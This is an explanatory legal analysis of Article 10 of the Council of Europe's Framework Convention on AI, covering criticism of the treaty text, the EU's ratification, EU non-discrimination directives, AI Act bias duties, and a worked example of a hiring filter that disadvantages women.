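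Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, representing 48 authorities from 38 states, objected to the final text on 15 March, the day after the last plenary meeting ended. It regretted that the text lacked "critical elements" that CAHAI had agreed and the Committee of Ministers had approved. It listed full coverage of the private sector first, which would have brought the Convention into line with the non-discrimination duties that companies already have under national and EU law. It also criticised the national security exception and wanted stronger oversight and a more effective way for people to contest AI decisions. It did not object to the wording of Article 10 itself.

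The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, made a similar complaint a month later. In its opinion of 18 April, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), it called the different treatment of private actors a "significant loophole" and urged all member states to apply the Convention's principles and obligations fully to companies. The vote was 66 to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

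The Assembly also regretted that the negotiators had not worded equality and non-discrimination as individual rights. None of the six versions did, not even the strict one of 2022, although the first three drafts gave people a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. But the Assembly proposed no amendments to Article 10 or Article 17, and the amendments it did propose dealt with matters such as national security, the environment and whistleblowers.

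### The case for flexibility

The negotiators defended the general wording by saying that the Parties would have different legal systems and traditions and would use AI in very different settings. The Parliamentary Assembly accepted much of this argument. It valued the treaty partly for its global reach, and understood that the need to accommodate diverse systems had led to "very general and abstract provisions".

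This argument is strongest for paragraph 2. A state whose constitution restricts racial preferences might have refused to join a treaty that required "special measures", and a milder duty can achieve more than a stricter one that the state never accepts. The argument is less convincing for private companies, because many negotiating states, including the United States, already forbid private employers to discriminate. Different legal traditions therefore do not explain why the duty had to be looser for them.

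The negotiators also expected other instruments to fill in the details later, and work on one had begun before they finished. According to the Council of Europe, a separate committee of experts met in February 2024 and discussed its task of drafting a recommendation on AI and equality by the end of 2025. The result was the 2026 Recommendation, which provides those details only for Council of Europe members.

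## What does Article 10 add to EU non-discrimination law?

Paragraph 1 of Article 10 adds very little to the EU's existing ban on discrimination. Paragraph 2 may add more, because it requires measures to reduce inequality, while EU law mostly just permits such measures.

### How the EU joined the Convention

The EU signed the Convention in September 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed ratification on 3 June 2025. Ratification needed the approval of the European Parliament and of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. Two parliamentary committees backed the proposal by 77 votes to 19 in January 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 21 April in *Council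 Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified the Convention in May.

Under that decision only the Union becomes a Party. The governments reasoned that the Convention overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU laws that the Union alone has the power to join. Germany, for example, does not plan a separate ratification. But under the EU treaties, agreements that the Union concludes also bind its member states, so EU law will require a German ministry to respect the Convention once it is in force.

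The EU's declaration on private actors covers companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It relies mainly on the AI Act and adds that other EU law "may also apply". The AI Act is an odd fit for Article 10 because it contains no general ban on discrimination, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. If an online shop's pricing software charges people of one ethnic origin more, their main protection is EU equality law.

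### Article 27(2): EU rules between EU members

Article 27(2) of the Convention requires Parties that are EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with each other. The same applies to other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which matters for countries such as Norway that take part in the EU's internal market.

The clause does not exempt the EU from the Convention. EU rules must respect the Convention's object and purpose, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report confirms that the Convention applies in full between the EU and other Parties. If Canada ratified the Convention and complained that the EU was neglecting Article 10, the EU could not reply that only its own rules applied.

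For now the clause has little effect within the EU, because no member state is due to become a Party. This could change if the Union cannot get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. In that case, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join as well.

The governments also decided that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had argued that the AI Act already covers the Convention's principles, including equality, and that Article 10 is "fully consistent" with EU non-discrimination legislation. It is easy to show that the two are consistent, but harder to establish whether EU law does everything Article 10 requires.

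### Which EU rules correspond to Article 10?

According to the Explanatory Report, paragraph 1 may refer to the equality chapter of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and to six directives. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their national law.

| Article 10 | EU rule | Grounds | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Charter, Article 21 | Any ground, including sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation | Acts of EU institutions, and of member states when they implement EU law |
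| Paragraph 1 | Charter, Article 23 | Sex | All areas, within the same limit |
| Paragraph 1 | Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services, housing |
| Paragraph 1 | Directive 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
| Paragraph 1 | Directive 2006/54 | Sex | Employment, pay, vocational training, occupational pensions |
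| Paragraph 1 | Directive 2010/41 | Sex | Self-employment |
| Paragraph 1 | Directive 79/7 | Sex | Statutory social security |
| Paragraph 1 | Directive 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, but not education, media content or advertising |
| Paragraph 2 | Charter, Article 23, and Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Sex | Advantages for the under-represented sex; the treaty article covers working life |
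| Paragraph 2 | Positive-action clauses in all the directives above except 79/7 | As in each directive | As in each directive |

The largest gap in EU non-discrimination law is in goods and services. If a bank's AI system turns down a borrower, she can rely on an equality directive if the reason was her ethnic origin or sex, but not if it was her age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. The directives also do not cover these four grounds in schools, healthcare or social security. Many national laws go further, but protection then depends on where a person lives.

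In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to close this gap. It needs the agreement of every member state, which it has never had. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and its status has been unclear since. *Artificial Intelligence, Gender Equality and algorithmic discrimination*, an April 2026 training presentation by the legal scholar Fabian Lütz, listed it as "withdrawn, back on table?".

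Article 10 does not close the gap either, because paragraph 1 covers discrimination only "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". The argument that it does is stronger for disability than for the other three grounds. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities bans all disability discrimination, and because the EU has ratified it, that ban is part of the international law that applies to the EU within its powers.

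### The AI Act and equality bodies

Under the equality directives, enforcement usually begins with a complaint. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, to look for bias before anyone complains. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

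The reference to fundamental rights makes this duty wider than the directives. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the provider of a bank's model must look for bias against older borrowers, even though no equality directive forbids the bank from treating them worse than younger ones.

A developer may need sensitive data for such checks. It cannot tell whether a model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group without some information on who belongs to that group. But EU data protection law generally forbids the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. The regulation gives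 the example of a scoring tool for public permits or licences that shuts out certain groups.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them. Article 77 gives public authorities that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, access to the documentation they need for their work. If the documents are not enough, these authorities can ask for a technical test of the system.

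Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, as the trade federation Leaseurope (2026) reports. Until then, the documents that equality bodies want may not exist.

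Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 strengthen equality bodies. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to give these bodies independence, adequate resources, powers of inquiry and a role in court cases. Earlier directives required an equality body only for race and sex. The new ones also require one for discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) on the draft 2026 Recommendation counts both directives among the laws that implement the Convention.

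### An illustrative example: a hiring filter

Suppose a public employer uses an AI filter to choose whom to interview, and the filter passes 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. It has no information about sex, but it lowers the score of anyone who has worked part-time. Lütz describes a similar "talent score" that falls with part-time work, family leave and low previous pay.

A rejected woman could claim indirect discrimination under Directive 2006/54. She would first have to show that the filter puts women at a "particular disadvantage". EU law sets no numerical threshold. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign, and here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the circumstances instead. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British employment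 rule. The Court doubted that this gap was large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years.

The gap in the example is 24 percentage points. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand samples of this size. A court would very probably accept that women were at a particular disadvantage.

These pass rates would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, but she is unlikely to know them. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a judge may count a refusal to give any information against the employer. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), it accepted that a claimant need not produce precise statistics she cannot easily obtain. The AI Act's right to an explanation helps only in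 part, because it covers the decision about her, not other applicants' results.

The employer can still try to justify the filter. Choosing people who will do the job well is a legitimate aim, but the employer must also show that the part-time penalty serves this aim and that no method that harms women less would work as well. Suppose that without the penalty the filter passes 50 men and 46 women and predicts performance just as accurately. The penalty is then unnecessary, and the employer loses. If the penalty made the predictions much better and nothing could replace it, the employer might win. The employer could not use this defence if the filter penalised maternity leave, because EU law treats that as direct discrimination.

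If the employer cannot justify the filter, the directive already forbids it, and Article 10(2) is not needed. Article 10(2) matters when the gap is lawful. Even then, a state could act without ordering this employer to change its filter, for example by paying for training for people who return from part-time work or by making public employers look for fairer criteria.

### Could the employer use different cut-offs for men and women?

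Suppose the employer keeps the filter but lowers the pass mark for women from 70 points to 60. This treats applicants differently because of their sex, so it is lawful only if it qualifies as positive action.

The Court of Justice has set limits on positive action in recruitment and promotion. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because it made an exception when reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

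If the filter decided who got the job, the lower pass mark would almost certainly be unlawful, because it is automatic, leaves no room for individual circumstances, and could favour a woman with 61 points over a man with 69.

But this filter only decides who gets an interview, and the Court has been more lenient at that stage. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse for jobs where women were under-represented. Public employers had to interview at least as many qualified women as men, or all the qualified women who applied, but the rule did not decide who was appointed. The lower pass mark might therefore be lawful if women are under-represented in these jobs and 60 points is enough to show that a person is qualified.

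The employer could also argue that the lower mark only cancels out the filter's bias, so that a woman with 60 points is as good a candidate as a man with 70. None of these cases involved software or tested that argument. Removing the part-time penalty for everyone would be safer, because it needs no positive-action defence.

### The EU's position on the 2026 Recommendation

The EU was wary of new equality duties for companies when the Council of Europe drafted the 2026 Recommendation. In September 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU accept the draft only if it did not recommend "additional positive obligations" on AI providers and users to promote equality, or an open-ended restriction on the use of AI. The draft would also have to avoid singling out sectors beyond the AI Act's high-risk areas, or use more flexible wording for them.

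After the experts revised the draft in October, the EU softened its conditions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025), in the text put to ministers in November, set out that the EU would not object unless someone changed the draft to recommend measures that conflicted with the AI Act's obligations or went beyond them. The Commission did not get everything it had wanted on sectors. For example, the adopted Recommendation recommends particular attention to housing, although the AI Act has no separate high-risk category for it.

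Bulgaria abstained because of the word "gender". In a statement that the Council of the European Union circulated with the draft decision, Bulgaria cited two rulings by its Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court found that the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women promoted ideas about gender incompatible with the Bulgarian constitution. In 2021 it held that "sex" in the constitution has only a biological meaning. Bulgaria therefore said it would read the Recommendation's gender-related terms as referring to biological sex, meaning women and men.

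Hungary also said that it reads "gender" as "sex". It opposed the decision on legal grounds as well, arguing that a text on equality should rest on the EU's powers to combat discrimination, not its powers over the internal market.

These statements concern the Recommendation, but Article 10 of the Convention also refers to "gender equality". Neither government can narrow existing EU law by declaration, and the Court of Justice has held since *P v S* (1996) that the ban on sex discrimination protects people dismissed because of gender reassignment. The dispute is more likely to matter for measures under paragraph 2, where governments have more choice. A government that shares Bulgaria's view could fund work on AI bias against women but not on bias against transgender people.

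### Does Article 10 make any difference inside the EU?

EU institutions have mostly said that EU law already satisfies the Convention. The parliamentary committees called it "an international baseline" and said that the AI Act and other EU laws already provide higher and more detailed protection. This view is convincing for Article 10(1), which refers back to existing law and is much less precise than the directives.

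It is less convincing for paragraph 2. The positive-action rules in the table allow member states to act but do not require them to. Some EU law does require active steps. The EU treaties commit the Union to aim to eliminate inequalities between women and men in all its activities, and a 2022 directive sets targets for the boards of large listed companies. But these rules are not specific to AI, and they require much less on religion, age or disability. The AI Act's bias checks come closest to what paragraph 2 requires, but for high-risk systems they start only in December 2027.

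Article 10 could also influence how judges interpret EU law. The Court of Justice interprets EU legislation, as far as possible, in line with international agreements that the Union has concluded. In *HK Danmark* (2013), it used the UN disability convention to interpret "disability" in Directive 2000/78 more broadly, so that it can include a long-term illness that hinders a person at work. A judge could similarly cite Article 10 when deciding how thoroughly a public employer must assess its hiring software for bias. But Article 10 is vaguer than the UN definition of disability, so it is more likely to support an interpretation that judges already favour than to lead them to a new one.

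A jobseeker probably could not base a claim on Article 10 alone. The EU Court of Justice lets people rely directly on an international agreement only if the provision is clear and unconditional, and in 2014 it held that the UN disability convention did not meet this test.

Article 10 could also influence EU law through technical standards. The AI Act requires the people who write these standards to take existing international standards into account. For this reason, the decision put to ministers in November 2025 treated even the non-binding 2026 Recommendation as capable of legal effects. Hungary disagreed. If the other governments were right, standard-setters could also use Article 10, for example to support a requirement that developers report error rates separately for women and men.

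In its reports to the other Parties, the EU can list its directives under paragraph 1, but under paragraph 2 it will need to name measures that aim to reduce inequality.
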